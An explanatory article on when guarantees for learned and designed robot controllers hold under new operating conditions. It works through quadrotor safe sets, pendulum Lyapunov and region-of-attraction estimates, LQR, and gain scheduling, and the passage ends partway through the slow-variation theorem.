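# How learned robot controllers generalise to new operating conditions, and why their guarantees often do not

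## What a guarantee about a robot controller says

A robot controller is a rule that turns measurements into motor commands, usually many times a second. Control theory, which studies such rules, has traditionally worked with controllers that engineers derive from equations of motion. A learned controller does the same job but gets its parameters from data or trial and error. For example, a neural network learns to copy the movements of human demonstrators, or an algorithm adjusts a few gains until the robot flies better.

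Both sorts end up in conditions their designers did not anticipate, such as a heavier load, a gust of wind or a differently lit kitchen, and they often still work. Some also have a guarantee, a proof that the robot will remain stable, avoid collisions or finish its task as long as certain conditions hold. Whether the controller still works in the new conditions is a separate question from whether its guarantee still applies there.

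### One robot, written as an equation

A small helicopter with four rotors, a quadrotor, is enough to fix the terms if we let it move only up and down. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, flew such a machine in a room while an algorithm learned to control its height. Its state x has two parts, the altitude x₁ and the vertical speed x₂. The command u is the thrust, between 0 and 1. With a prime for the rate of change, their model reads:

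x₁' = x₂

x₂' = k_T·u + g + k₀ + d(x)

Here g is gravity (−9.8 m/s²), k_T and k₀ are constants that the experimenters found by running the motors with the aircraft on a scale, and d(x) is whatever acceleration the rest of the formula misses.

The plant is the physical system under control: the aircraft, anything strapped to it and the air it flies in. The controller is a rule u = π(x). Connect the two and they form a closed loop, in which thrust changes the altitude and the altitude changes the next thrust. Stability and safety belong to this loop and not to the controller alone, since gains that hold one aircraft steady may shake a lighter one. The operating condition, c, is whatever lies outside the controller's choice and still affects the outcome, for instance wind, payload or a tired battery. In general form the plant is

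x' = f(x, u, c)

and the closed loop is x' = f(x, π(x), c). For the quadrotor, c settles which function d is: still air gives one, a fan on the floor gives another.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward, call the same device a contextual Markov decision process. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a process in which the possible states and actions stay fixed while the context c changes the dynamics, the reward and the distribution of starting states. This is a problem for any controller that cannot observe c, because the same action in the same observed state may have opposite effects in two contexts.

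### Property, conditions, confidence

A guarantee consists of a proven property of the closed loop and the conditions under which the proof holds, called the conditions of validity. If the proof involves chance or sampling, the guarantee also includes a confidence level. For example, a guarantee for the quadrotor might be that it will not touch the floor or the ceiling at 2.8 m, provided that it starts in a certain set of states and the model's acceleration error never exceeds 2 m/s².

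Suppose, for illustration, that full thrust accelerates the aircraft upwards at 6 m/s², net of gravity, when the model is exact. If the true acceleration could be up to 2 m/s² lower, only 4 m/s² is certain, and an aircraft falling at v m/s needs up to v²/8 metres to stop, or half a metre at 2 m/s. If the floor is the only hazard, the safe set contains every state in which the aircraft is at least v²/8 metres above the floor. A supervisor that commands full thrust at the edge of this set will keep the aircraft off the floor, whatever a learned controller does inside the set. Fisac and colleagues compute the set numerically, as a game in which the disturbance always takes its most harmful permitted value, and then supervise the learning algorithm in this way.

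A proof of this kind shows that a model has a property. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems and extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. They state that if the model has the property and the assumptions hold for a particular robot in its environment, then the robot has the property too. The theorem does not establish that the assumptions hold, because that depends on the particular robot and its conditions at the time.

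### Stability, safety and success

A proof can concern stability, safety or success, and the difference matters. Stability here means that the state returns to its target after a disturbance. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) draws a finer distinction between a system that stays close to the desired state and one that converges to it. Safety means that the state never enters a forbidden set, in this case the floor and the ceiling. One instant of contact violates it, however safe the rest of the flight is. Success means that the robot does the task, such as following a reference height or putting the cup in the cupboard.

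A controller can easily have one of these properties without the other. A quadrotor's controller may converge in the equations to a target 10 cm above the floor, even though its first overshoot takes the quadrotor into the ground. The opposite happened in a laboratory experiment in which Fisac and colleagues released a quadrotor in mid-air with all its learned gains set to zero. It dropped, and the supervisor applied full thrust to stop the fall. Until about 40 seconds into the flight, the quadrotor mostly hung just above the floor, safe but making little progress with its task. By 60 seconds it was roughly following its reference.

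A guarantee about a robot controller does not necessarily mean that the robot will complete its task. In the survey by Li and colleagues, safety accounts for 27% of the labels they attached to guarantees, performance for 18% and stability for 3%. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety: constraints that hold at every step, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the designer only encourages, for example by penalising violations in the cost function. Such a penalty may make collisions rarer, but it provides no guarantee on its own.

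### What may change

New conditions can mean a new starting state for the same machine in the same room. If the example quadrotor is released 30 cm above the floor, already falling at 2 m/s, it will hit the floor even if the model is exact, because it needs 33 cm to stop. In stability analysis, the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to its target is called the region of attraction. Li and colleagues found that many claims of safety and robustness hold only from a declared set of starting states, so two methods that are both called "robust" may cover sets that don't overlap.

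The dynamics change when a payload or a worn rotor alters the effect of a given thrust. In the notation above, this changes the function f.

The surroundings may also change while the dynamics stay the same. A new obstacle enlarges the forbidden set. New lighting or a new tablecloth changes only what the controller receives, so the measurement has to be written as y = h(x, c) and the controller as u = π(y). The quadrotor experiments avoided this problem because a motion-capture system in the room supplied the full state, which a robot that steers by its own camera does not have. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), reports that vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement, remain highly sensitive to lighting, to the pose and appearance of objects, and even to the phrasing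 of the instruction.

Research on guarantees has addressed f much more than h. In the count by Li and colleagues, 53.8% of the assumption labels concern the model and 8.5% concern sensing and perception. A proof that covers a heavier payload may not cover a change in lighting, such as low sun through a window.

### Every condition, or most of them

Guarantees also differ in how they cover the possible values of c. A worst-case guarantee has the form "for every c in a set C, and every starting state in a set X₀, the property holds". A probabilistic guarantee has the form "for c drawn from a distribution D, the property holds with probability at least 1 − ε". If the evidence is a finite number of trials, a probabilistic guarantee usually also includes a confidence, 1 − δ, that the trials were not misleadingly favourable.

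We cannot tell from a worst-case statement what happens at any c outside C, even one just past the edge, or how likely such a c is. A probabilistic statement does not identify the conditions under which the controller fails, and it does not cover conditions drawn from a distribution other than D.

A larger C leaves the robot less room to move, so designers choose bounds that seem ample and do not widen them further. If the quadrotor's designer allows for a model error of 5 m/s² instead of 2, only 1 m/s² of upward acceleration is certain, and an aircraft falling at 2 m/s needs two metres to stop, in a room 2.8 m high. At 6 m/s², the guarantee covers no falling aircraft at all. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which discusses safeguards for robots whose surroundings drift, likewise excludes abrupt changes beyond the assumed disturbance bounds from the guarantee.

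A probabilistic guarantee depends on D, the distribution of conditions it covers. If a delivery drone succeeds in 99% of conditions drawn from D, and the remaining 1% are all strong crosswinds, an operator on an exposed coast will see it fail much more often than 1% of the time, even though the 99% figure is correct. D may cover more than the weather. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), each random scenario combines a starting state with a sequence of disturbances. For the guarantee to apply to a new case, that case has to resemble the sampled ones in some precise sense. The usual requirement is exchangeability, which means roughly that the order in which old and new cases arrive carries no information. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) studies a setting where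 this fails because the training and test distributions have different supports. Some contexts can occur in one and never in the other, so a success rate over the training contexts does not guarantee success in the test contexts.

Many guarantees combine the two forms, so it matters what the probability applies to. Fisac and colleagues estimate the model error from flight data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a function and puts error bars on it. They then take the 95% interval at each state and calculate the worst case within those intervals. The 95% applies to each state separately, so the probability that the bound is right at every state along a flight is at most 95%, and usually lower.

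### Outside the conditions of validity

A guarantee has the form "if the conditions hold, the property holds". When the conditions fail, the guarantee no longer proves that the property holds, but the robot may still work correctly.

When the same aircraft is 80 cm above the floor and falling at 2 m/s, it is inside the safe set for an error of up to 2 m/s². If the true error is 3 m/s² downwards, the guarantee's premise is false, but the aircraft still stops after 67 cm. If the error is 4 m/s² downwards, it needs a metre to stop, so it crashes. An upward error of 5 m/s² breaks the premise by a wide margin but helps the aircraft stop, at least while the danger is the floor. Fisac and colleagues note in one of their proofs that not every disturbance outside the bound is unfavourable.

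They also prove that it is enough for the error bound to be correct on a single level set of the safety function, that is, at all states with one particular safety margin. A continuous trajectory cannot lose that margin without passing through those states. Earlier work assumed that the bound was correct everywhere, or at least everywhere between floor and ceiling. The conditions under which a guarantee holds therefore depend on the proof as well as on the robot, and a better proof can widen them without any change to the controller.

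Their flights include a case of each outcome. In one, the aircraft began with a safe set that they had computed for an error of up to 1.5 m/s² everywhere. The trajectory later left that set, so the original guarantee no longer covered it, but the aircraft still stayed clear of the floor and ceiling. The last safe set they computed, with more flight data, contained the whole flight, which means the first set had been smaller than necessary.

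The failure occurred with a lighter quadrotor and a bound of 2 m/s² on the model's error, which was ample for ordinary flight. About 45 seconds into the test, the experimenters switched on a floor fan aimed sideways and slightly upwards at the aircraft. The controllers for attitude and lateral position had to work harder against the airflow, and this extra effort affected the vertical motion as a force that the model did not include. When the team ran the test without an online check of the model, the aircraft repeatedly struck the ground, even though the supervisor was running with its safe set throughout. The crashes did not contradict the theorem, because it applies only while the model's error stays within the bound, and the fan pushed the error beyond it.

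How a controller behaves outside the conditions of its guarantee has to be tested separately for each new condition. The fan example does not show that a robot outside those conditions is probably about to crash, nor does the other flight justify ignoring them.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

All this assumes that someone can state the conditions. For a designed controller that is usually possible, at least in part, because the engineer had to write down a model and some bounds before deriving anything. Brunke and colleagues describe a traditional division between control theory, which starts from a given model and offers guarantees for known operating conditions, and reinforcement learning, which starts from data and adapts readily to new contexts but gives up formal guarantees.

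For a learned controller, the conditions on a guarantee are often implicit in the training data. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026), on robots that learn from demonstrations, includes a proposition that a robot of a certain type, following an imitation-learned policy, can carry out any obstacle-free, line-of-sight movement from its current state to the goal. According to the remarks, this holds when both states lie near the distribution of the demonstrations. The paper doesn't specify how near, so a user who wanted a distance would have to work it out from the recordings. By contrast, an engineer can at least try to check a condition such as "the model error is at most 2 m/s²" with an accelerometer.

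Agia points out that an observer cannot easily tell whether a modern policy is operating within the support of its training data, or whether the data there is dense enough to rely on, so a shift too small to notice may take the policy outside that support. He adds that an image unlike the training images need not lead to failure. Li and colleagues find that even when a system contains a neural network, its guarantee rarely comes with an explicit assumption about the network. Most researchers cover the network with general assumptions about the model instead.

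A guarantee can have written conditions even when the controller is learned. The quadrotor's gains were learned and initially poor, yet its guarantee included an explicit bound, because the proof concerned the supervisor and assumed nothing about the learner. But that calculation involved two state variables, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that it scales poorly as the number grows. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) still describes safety for general high-dimensional nonlinear systems as an open problem.

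## Linearisation and the region where it can be trusted

One way to get a proof for a robot with many state variables is to study it only near one state. The designer picks an equilibrium, such as a hover or an upright balance, as the operating point and replaces the equations of motion with their first-order approximation there. These linear equations are easy to analyse even with dozens of variables. However, the proof holds only in some region around the operating point, and the theorem behind it does not give the size of that region.

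### A pendulum and its linear model

Imagine an arm balancing upright on a motor, with a mass m at the end of a weightless rod of length l. If θ is the tilt from upright and u is the motor's torque, then

m l² θ'' = m g l sin θ + u

Gravity tips the arm further over once it leans. The controller is u = −Kθ − Dθ', which acts like a spring and a damper. In this example, the rod is 1 m long, K = 15 N·m/rad, and the motor can deliver at most 5 N·m in either direction. The analysis is the same whether the gains K and D are calculated or learned.

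The Taylor expansion of the sine is θ − θ³/6 + …, so near upright we can keep θ and drop the rest, an error of half a percent at 10°. The closed loop becomes

m l² θ'' + D θ' + (K − m g l) θ = 0

This is the equation of a damped mass on a spring of stiffness K − m g l. With some damping, the arm returns to upright if the stiffness is positive, which here requires 15 > 9.81 m, or a mass below about 1.53 kg. With a heavier payload, the torque from gravity exceeds the controller's correcting torque at even the smallest tilt.

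The same step works for any closed loop x' = f(x), with the controller inside f, the operating condition held fixed and the equilibrium moved to x = 0. If f has a derivative there, we can write

f(x) = A x + h(x)

where A is the matrix of partial derivatives at the operating point and h(x) is the remainder. As x approaches zero, the ratio ‖h(x)‖/‖x‖ goes to zero too.

### What the indirect method proves

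Lyapunov's indirect method tests stability using the eigenvalues of A, which set how fast solutions of x' = A x grow or decay. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, the operating point of the full nonlinear system is locally asymptotically stable, meaning that trajectories starting close enough stay close and converge to it. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the operating point is unstable. If none has a positive real part but at least one has a zero real part, the linear model does not determine whether the operating point is stable.

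The proof of the stable case in LibreTexts' *Lypanunov's Indirect Method* is short. Call a symmetric matrix P positive definite if xᵀPx is positive for every x other than zero. When A is stable, the equation AᵀP + PA = −Q has a positive definite solution P for any positive definite Q, and V(x) = xᵀPx serves as a kind of squared distance from the operating point. Along the nonlinear system, V changes at the rate

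V' = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀP h(x) ≤ −[λ_min(Q) − 2 λ_max(P) ‖h(x)‖/‖x‖] ‖x‖²

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Since ‖h(x)‖/‖x‖ shrinks to zero, there must be some radius r inside which the bracket is positive and V falls.

The argument requires only that some r exists. The size of r depends on how quickly h grows, which A does not determine. Two pendulums can have the same A, yet one with a strong motor may recover from 40° and one with a weak motor from 2°.

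In the example, the borderline case occurs at 1.53 kg, where m g l equals K. The linear stiffness is then zero, so stability depends on the terms that the linearisation dropped. The net restoring torque is K(θ − sin θ), which is positive for any small lean, so the upright position is stable, though the pull towards it is extremely weak.

### Putting a number on the neighbourhood

Lyapunov's direct method applies V to the nonlinear system itself. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) states the result for a V that is zero at the operating point and positive elsewhere. If V' is negative throughout a bounded level set {x : V(x) ≤ ρ}, except at the operating point, every trajectory that starts in the set stays there and converges to the operating point, so the set lies inside the region of attraction. The set has to be a level set because a trajectory can leave a ball even if V decreases throughout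 it, since the level sets may be long and thin.

For the pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and D = 4 N·m·s/rad, setting Q to the identity matrix in the equation for P gives V = 1.16θ² + 0.19θθ' + 0.15θ'². Approximating the sine is harmless for tilts up to about 29°, as long as the motor can supply the torque that the controller commands. The torque limit becomes a problem at much smaller tilts. The largest ball in which the controller never commands more than 5 N·m has a radius of 0.32, in units that mix radians with radians per second, and the largest level set inside this ball reaches only 6.4° from rest. If we instead enlarge the level set until it touches the states where the motor saturates, it reaches 17°.

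A better V does better still. Take the arm's kinetic energy, add its potential energy, and add the energy that the controller's spring would store if its force stopped growing at 5 N·m:

V = ½ m l² θ'² + m g l (cos θ − 1) + S(θ)

Here S(θ) is ½Kθ² up to 19.1°, where the spring reaches the torque limit, and rises by 5 J per radian after that. This V never increases, because the damping term can only oppose the motion. It can stay constant for a moment, for example when the arm pauses at the end of a swing. By LaSalle's invariance principle, the state still converges to the largest set in which it could remain forever with V constant, and the only such state inside the level set is the upright position.

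V rises with the tilt until gravity's torque equals the motor's limit, at sin θ = 5/9.81, or 30.6°, so ρ can be raised to the value of V at that tilt. The 1 kg arm recovers when released from rest at any smaller tilt and falls from any larger one. Three valid calculations for the same controller and plant therefore give 6.4°, 17° and 30.6°, and only the last is the true limit from rest.

Even this set excludes some states from which a moving arm would recover. Its level, 0.47 J, allows a speed of up to 0.97 rad/s as the arm passes upright, but a slightly faster arm would also recover because damping removes energy. Full braking torque could stop an arm leaving upright at 1.6 rad/s before it reached the point of no return. This controller's actual limit is between these two speeds.

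### A larger tilt and a heavier load

The 1 kg arm falls when released from rest at 35°, even though the plant has not changed and every parameter in the equation is correct. It falls because this state is outside the region where the proof holds. The linear model cannot predict the fall, because its recovery curve from 35° is the curve from 3.5° scaled up by ten.

When the mass is increased to 1.5 kg, the linear model still indicates stability, although the stiffness falls from 5.19 to 0.285 N·m/rad. But the point of no return moves in to sin θ = 5/14.7, about 20°, so an arm released at 25° now falls, even though that tilt was safe with the lighter load. The energy margin shrinks far more than the angle does, from 0.47 J to 0.025 J, and the maximum certified speed at upright drops from 0.97 to 0.18 rad/s. An operator who checked only the eigenvalues, or tested only with gentle releases,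 would have no warning that a light knock could now topple the arm.

Above 1.53 kg, no stable neighbourhood around upright remains, but the arm need not fall immediately. At 1.54 kg it drifts away from upright and settles at a lean of about 12°, where the sine curve has flattened enough for the spring to hold it. From about 1.56 kg, the motor saturates before the arm reaches a balance, and the arm falls.

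The old region was certified for the old plant, so staying inside it does not guarantee stability with the heavier load. The certificate has to cover the load as well. One option is a common Lyapunov function, a single V that decreases along the trajectories of every plant in a stated range. Tedrake illustrates this with the system x' = −x + αx³. For α = 1, the region of attraction of the origin is |x| < 1. If α is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.5, the function V = ½x² certifies the smaller region |x| < √(2/3), about 0.82, for every α in that range.

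### LQR and its cost-to-go

Designers rarely pick K and D by hand. The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, chooses the feedback u = −Kx that minimises the total cost

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

for the linear model x' = Ax + Bu, where the weights Q and R say how much the designer minds deviation and effort. The solution takes one matrix equation, the Riccati equation AᵀS + SA − SBR⁻¹BᵀS + Q = 0, and the gain is K = R⁻¹BᵀS.

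For the pendulum, the algebra gives a stiffness of m g l + √((m g l)² + q/R), where q is the weight on tilt. An LQR stiffness is therefore never less than 2 m g l, which is 19.6 N·m/rad at 1 kg, so the hand-picked 15 could not have come from LQR. An LQR designed at 1 kg keeps the upright position stable until the mass has doubled. It therefore tolerates more load, but the same motor still cannot overcome gravity beyond 30.6° at 1 kg, whatever the stiffness.

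The matrix S also gives the cost-to-go V(x) = xᵀSx, the cost that the linear closed loop will still accumulate from state x. The running cost is positive until the robot reaches the target, so V decreases until then, which makes it a Lyapunov function for the linear model and a good candidate for the nonlinear plant. In the nonlinear plant, the remainder h(x) adds a term 2xᵀS h(x) to V', and the certificate extends to the lowest level of V at which this term cancels the decrease.

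Jaffar (2026), in *Reachability Guarantees for Cart-Pole Swing-Up and Stabilization*, computed that level for a simulated pendulum on a cart by searching outwards along rays from the upright position. The ellipsoid extends to 1.44 rad of tilt, more than 80°, and to 2.24 m of cart travel. These are its extremes along separate axes, so a state that combines both lies far outside it. The model has a frictionless track and no limit on the force, which helps explain why the certified tilt is so much larger than in the example above.

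### Checking that V falls everywhere inside

With two variables and a convenient energy function, we could find ρ by hand. Usually a computer has to check the sign of V' throughout the level set, which is the hard part of the method.

The simplest approach is sampling. *Region of Attraction (RoA) estimation*, from the DFKI-RIC Underactuated Lab's documentation for an open pendulum project at the German Research Center for AI (DFKI), describes an algorithm that starts with a large ρ and draws random states from the level set. If V' is not negative at a sampled state, the algorithm lowers ρ to the value of V there. The estimate can only shrink, so stopping too early leaves ρ too high, and any small region where V' is not negative stays inside the estimate if no sample hits it.

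Sums-of-squares optimisation closes this gap for polynomial systems. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative anywhere, and a convex optimisation called semidefinite programming can search for such a decomposition. To restrict the question to the level set, we look for a second polynomial λ(x) such that

−V'(x) + λ(x)(V(x) − ρ) and λ(x) are both sums of squares

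Inside the level set, V − ρ is negative or zero, so the added term cannot increase the expression. If the expression is still nonnegative, −V' must be nonnegative there too. Outside the level set, the added term can be arbitrarily large, so the condition implies nothing about V'.

The system x' = −x + x³ is simple enough to work through by hand. With V = x², we have V' = −2x² + 2x⁴, and the multiplier λ = 2x² reduces −V' − λ(ρ − V) to 2(1 − ρ)x². This is a square for every ρ ≤ 1 and strictly positive away from zero for every ρ < 1, which recovers the true region |x| < 1. No multiplier exists for ρ > 1, because V' is positive just outside that region. A solver fixes ρ, tests whether a λ exists, and tries a larger ρ if it finds one.

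It can also improve V, but the unknown coefficients of V then multiply those of λ, so the problem is no longer convex. Tedrake describes alternately solving for λ with V fixed and for V with λ fixed, which usually settles after a few rounds but is not guaranteed to find the best answer. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) addresses such nonconvex problems directly, and its region-of-attraction examples include the flight control laws of the F/A-18 fighter. Other researchers train a neural network to serve as V.

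A robot's equations of motion are not quite polynomial, because its joints rotate and introduce sines and cosines. Replacing sin θ and cos θ with variables s and c, where s² + c² = 1, gives an exact polynomial form for most rigid robots, but the feedback term −Kθ contains the angle itself and doesn't fit that form. The DFKI lab instead uses a third-order Taylor model of its pendulum. Strictly, the certificate then applies to the Taylor model, not the pendulum. The model understates gravity, which is the dangerous direction for an error, but by less than 0.1% at 30° and by 7.5% at 90°.

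### The DFKI pendulum

Gross, Maywald and colleagues, in *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller*, tested region-of-attraction estimates on a real arm at DFKI. The arm had a mass of 0.676 kg centred 0.45 m from the axis, so gravity's torque peaked at 2.98 N·m when the arm was horizontal. The motor could produce 6 N·m, but the team capped the controller's torque at a half, a quarter or an eighth of gravity's peak. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, these caps make recovery from rest impossible beyond 30°, 14.5° and 7.2° respectively. In simulation, the team also tried a longer, lighter arm and a shorter, heavier one with the same peak gravitational torque, for nine cases in all.

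They compared two estimates. The baseline was the largest level set of the LQR cost-to-go that survived 500 random samples. Their own method solves the linear closed loop exactly, calculates the largest torque the controller will request from a given starting state, and accepts the state if that torque is below the cap. On its own, this rule accepted many states from which the simulated arm fell, so they also required that the error in the linearised gravity torque not exceed the cap. They then found no false acceptances among 100,000 random starts for each parameter set. The added condition is a rule of thumb that the tests support but do not prove.

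The new estimate had between 0.72 and 1.72 times the area of the baseline and was larger in four of the nine cases, mostly those with tight torque limits. Neither region contained the other, so each excluded some states from which the controller could recover.

In each of 570 hardware runs, a separate controller moved the arm to a random angle and pushed it with a random torque for half a second, then the LQR took over for ten seconds. The LQR recovered the arm from every tested state inside either estimate. The team counted 50 moments along each run as separate starting states, which gave 28,500 data points, but states from one run share their outcome, so the evidence is closer to 570 trials. All runs used the same arm, load and torque cap.

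A swing-up test gives a better idea of the region's shape. The LQR took over when the arm was about 75° from upright but moving back towards it at 4.4 rad/s, and stabilised it. It would have failed from rest at the same angle. The baseline ellipse did not contain the moving state, so using it would have delayed the switch.

The new method also took 1.4 milliseconds to prepare its test for a new set of parameters, while the baseline took 12.8 seconds. Gross and colleagues point out that this could matter for a robot whose inertia changes when it picks something up, since the old region no longer applies. But much of the difference may come from the code. The baseline took only 0.126 seconds in *Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems*, a later study of the same pendulum by Demirhan Coskun, Coskun and colleagues.

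That study changes V by adding an energy term to the LQR cost-to-go. The term has the form (a sin(θ/2) + b θ')², which is small when the arm leans one way and moves the other, as it did in the swing-up test. Over the same nine cases, the resulting regions were larger than both earlier estimates and took 0.143 seconds each to compute. Demirhan Coskun and colleagues call the regions certified, but they find ρ by sampling. They argue correctly that extra samples outside the level set can only make the estimate more cautious. However, the samples taken could still miss a violation. Dense sampling makes this unlikely with two state variables, but a miss becomes harder to rule out as variables are added.

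### Why the estimates are usually too small

The level sets of a quadratic V are ellipsoids, but the true region of attraction need not be one. The largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region touches its boundary at a few points and leaves out the rest of the region. Polynomials of higher degree can follow the boundary more closely, but the optimisation problem grows quickly with the degree and the number of variables.

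The test is also stricter than necessary. It requires V to fall at every instant, but a robot that recovers may first increase V, for example by driving its wheels away from the target to get underneath a falling body. If a sums-of-squares solver finds no certificate, the system may still be stable, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares and some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

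Bounds based on norms, like the one in the proof of the indirect method, are the most conservative. In *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis*, Fici and Ducard (2026) used that proof to calculate a certified radius for a small two-wheeled balancing robot under LQR. The radius was 0.027, in a norm that combines metres, radians and their rates, so even with every other state at equilibrium, the guarantee covers tilts of only up to about 1.6°. In *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026) had simulated the same robot from 5,000 random starts, with tilts of up to 86° and speeds of up to 1 m/s. In 58.48% of these runs, the robot reached the certified set, from which the proof guarantees convergence.

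Fici and Ducard build on this observation. If a state reaches the certified set within N steps under the model, it also belongs to the region of attraction, and as N grows, such states fill the entire region. Checking one state takes one simulation of 1,500 steps, or 15 seconds of simulated time. The resulting estimate is much less conservative than the original set and still rigorous for the model, apart from rounding errors, but it gives no formula for the boundary. The published map comes from a 600 by 600 grid over tilt and speed, with position and tilt rate held at zero, and a contour drawn between grid points is an interpolation.

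The gap is even wider for disturbances. Fici and Ducard evaluate their robustness condition for an unwanted motor voltage of up to 0.75 microvolts. In the earlier hardware test, the robot withstood 0.02-second pulses of up to 1.4 volts while driving at 0.5 m/s, and recovered from a tilt of 12°. At 1 m/s, the same pulses drove it outside the simulated region, to a tilt of 29°, and it fell. These are only two runs, but both agree with the simulated region, and the certified set would not have helped predict either outcome.

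### Saturation, friction and contact

The indirect method assumes that f is differentiable at the operating point. Saturation does not violate this assumption, because a motor that saturates at 5 N·m behaves exactly like an unlimited one near upright. Saturation therefore leaves A unchanged, but it can still determine the size of the region, as it does for the pendulum.

Static friction has no derivative at the operating point itself, because at zero speed the friction torque takes whatever value holds the arm still, up to a maximum. If the pendulum's joint can resist 0.1 N·m, the 1 kg arm may come to rest anywhere within 1.1° of upright, and the 1.5 kg arm, whose restoring torque is much weaker, anywhere within about 14°. Both arms stay up, but convergence to upright fails. Gross and colleagues saw a mild version of this when their arm stopped slightly short of upright after the swing-up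 while the motor kept pushing, probably because friction cancelled the motor's torque. Fici and Ducard's motors likewise don't respond to small voltages, so the controller adds a constant 0.625 volts in the direction of each command.

Contact is harder to linearise, because when a hand holds a box or a foot rests on the ground, the operating point lies at the edge between touching and not touching. We can infer little about the forces on one side of that edge from those on the other. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022) notes that the Taylor approximation no longer holds locally and that a linear model built from the gradient quickly becomes invalid.

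A common remedy is to smooth the contact, so that in the model the force begins a little before the surfaces meet and grows gradually. The smoothed model has derivatives, so LQR can be applied to it. Shirai, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Is Linear Feedback on Smoothed Dynamics Sufficient for Stabilizing Contact-Rich Plans?* with a two-armed robot that manipulates objects with its whole body. After experiments on more than 300 trajectories, they concluded that LQR seems insufficient to stabilise contact-rich plans. One difficulty is that if pressing harder moves a box away, a linear model implies that easing off far enough will pull it back, but a hand that only presses against the box cannot pull it.

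## Joining controllers designed at many operating points

A controller designed from a single linearisation has a guarantee only near one operating point. To cover more conditions, engineers use gain scheduling: they linearise the plant at a grid of operating points, design a linear controller at each, and use a measured quantity such as airspeed to select or blend the controllers during operation. In *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, Shamma and Athans report that this method is used to control jet engines, submarines and aircraft, but that the combined controller is not guaranteed to be stable even when every local design is excellent.

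### From a grid of designs to one controller

The same elevator movement pitches a fast aircraft much harder than a slow one, because aerodynamic force grows with the square of the airspeed. A gain that suits landing may therefore make the aircraft oscillate at cruising speed. *Gain Scheduling*, a set of Lund University lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, shows a pitch controller whose gains depend on airspeed, altitude and Mach number.

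The designer picks a scheduling variable θ that tracks the changes in the plant's dynamics, then designs a controller at each of several values of θ. Between these values, the controller usually uses a weighted average of the designed gains. For example, if an aircraft's gain is scheduled on speed and is 0.5 at 100 m/s and 0.3 at 200 m/s, it is 0.4 at 150 m/s. A robot arm that can weigh what it picks up could schedule its stiffness on the payload in the same way, and the gains at each payload could be learned or computed with LQR.

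A schedule responds only to changes that show up in θ. Ice on the wing alters the plant but not the airspeed reading, so the table returns the gains for a clean wing. (The X-15 rocket plane had a different system, which adjusted its gains from the aircraft's own response.)

Designers usually test the result one condition at a time. They hold θ constant, check the eigenvalues of the closed loop, and repeat for other values. A coarse grid could miss a bad value between two good ones, but a finer grid would fix that. More seriously, the closed loop can be unstable while θ changes even if every "frozen" system is stable. The real system obeys x' = A(θ(t))x, and the eigenvalues of A at each instant do not determine whether its solutions grow or decay.

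### The Shamma–Athans counterexample

In 1991, Shamma and Athans published an example that shows this, which Bernhardsson and Åström reproduce. The plant is a lightly damped oscillator whose stiffness depends on θ, with transfer function

1/(s² + 0.2s + 1 + 0.5θ), where −1 ≤ θ ≤ 1

An integrator in front of the plant removes steady errors. The controller combines an estimator, which reconstructs the plant's state from its measured output, with an LQR gain that acts on the estimate. The designers calculate both for the exact current value of θ, so they don't interpolate between grid points. For every constant θ, the loop has good robustness margins and the same fast step response, but when θ(t) = cos 2t, the output oscillates with growing amplitude.

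The identical step responses are a clue to the cause. The plant changes with θ but the response does not, so the controller must be cancelling the part of the plant that depends on θ, which is its resonance. Cancelling a resonance hides it from the response to a command without adding any damping. With the weights in this example, the estimator corrects one component of its error quickly, at a rate of 10 per second, and leaves the rest to follow the plant's own equation, approximately

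e'' + 0.2e' + (1 + 0.5θ)e = 0

At constant θ, this error decays as e^(−0.1t), so the frozen system is stable. A step command does not excite the error, but a push on the plant would leave it ringing for tens of seconds.

When θ = cos 2t, the stiffness oscillates at twice the natural frequency, as when a child pumps a swing. If the timing is right, the spring is soft while the mass moves outwards and stiff while it moves back, so each return releases more energy than the outward movement stored. For a stiffness variation of 0.5, the amplitude would grow at 0.5/4 = 0.125 per second without damping. Damping reduces this rate by 0.1 to about 0.025, so the error doubles roughly every 28 seconds. Bernhardsson and Åström note that the plant is unstable under this variation even without a controller. This controller does not damp the resonance, though one that did could have stabilised the plant.

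Slower changes are less dangerous. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, simulates the same example with θ = cos 0.02t and gets a response similar to those with θ held constant. But the simulation lasts ten seconds, during which θ moves only from 1 to 0.98, so it hardly tests the effect of variation.

### How slowly θ has to change

A stable linear system may amplify a disturbance before it dies away. Shamma and Athans attribute instability under changing θ to repeated growth of this kind, in which the plant changes before the decay sets in and the state starts growing again.

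Their slow-variation theorem turns this into a condition. Suppose that every frozen system satisfies

‖e^(A(τ)t)‖ ≤ m e^(−λt)

where m ≥ 1 limits the temporary amplification and λ is the eventual decay rate. If the matrix A changes at a rate of at most L, then the time-varying system is exponentially stable whenever

L < λ²/(4 m ln m)

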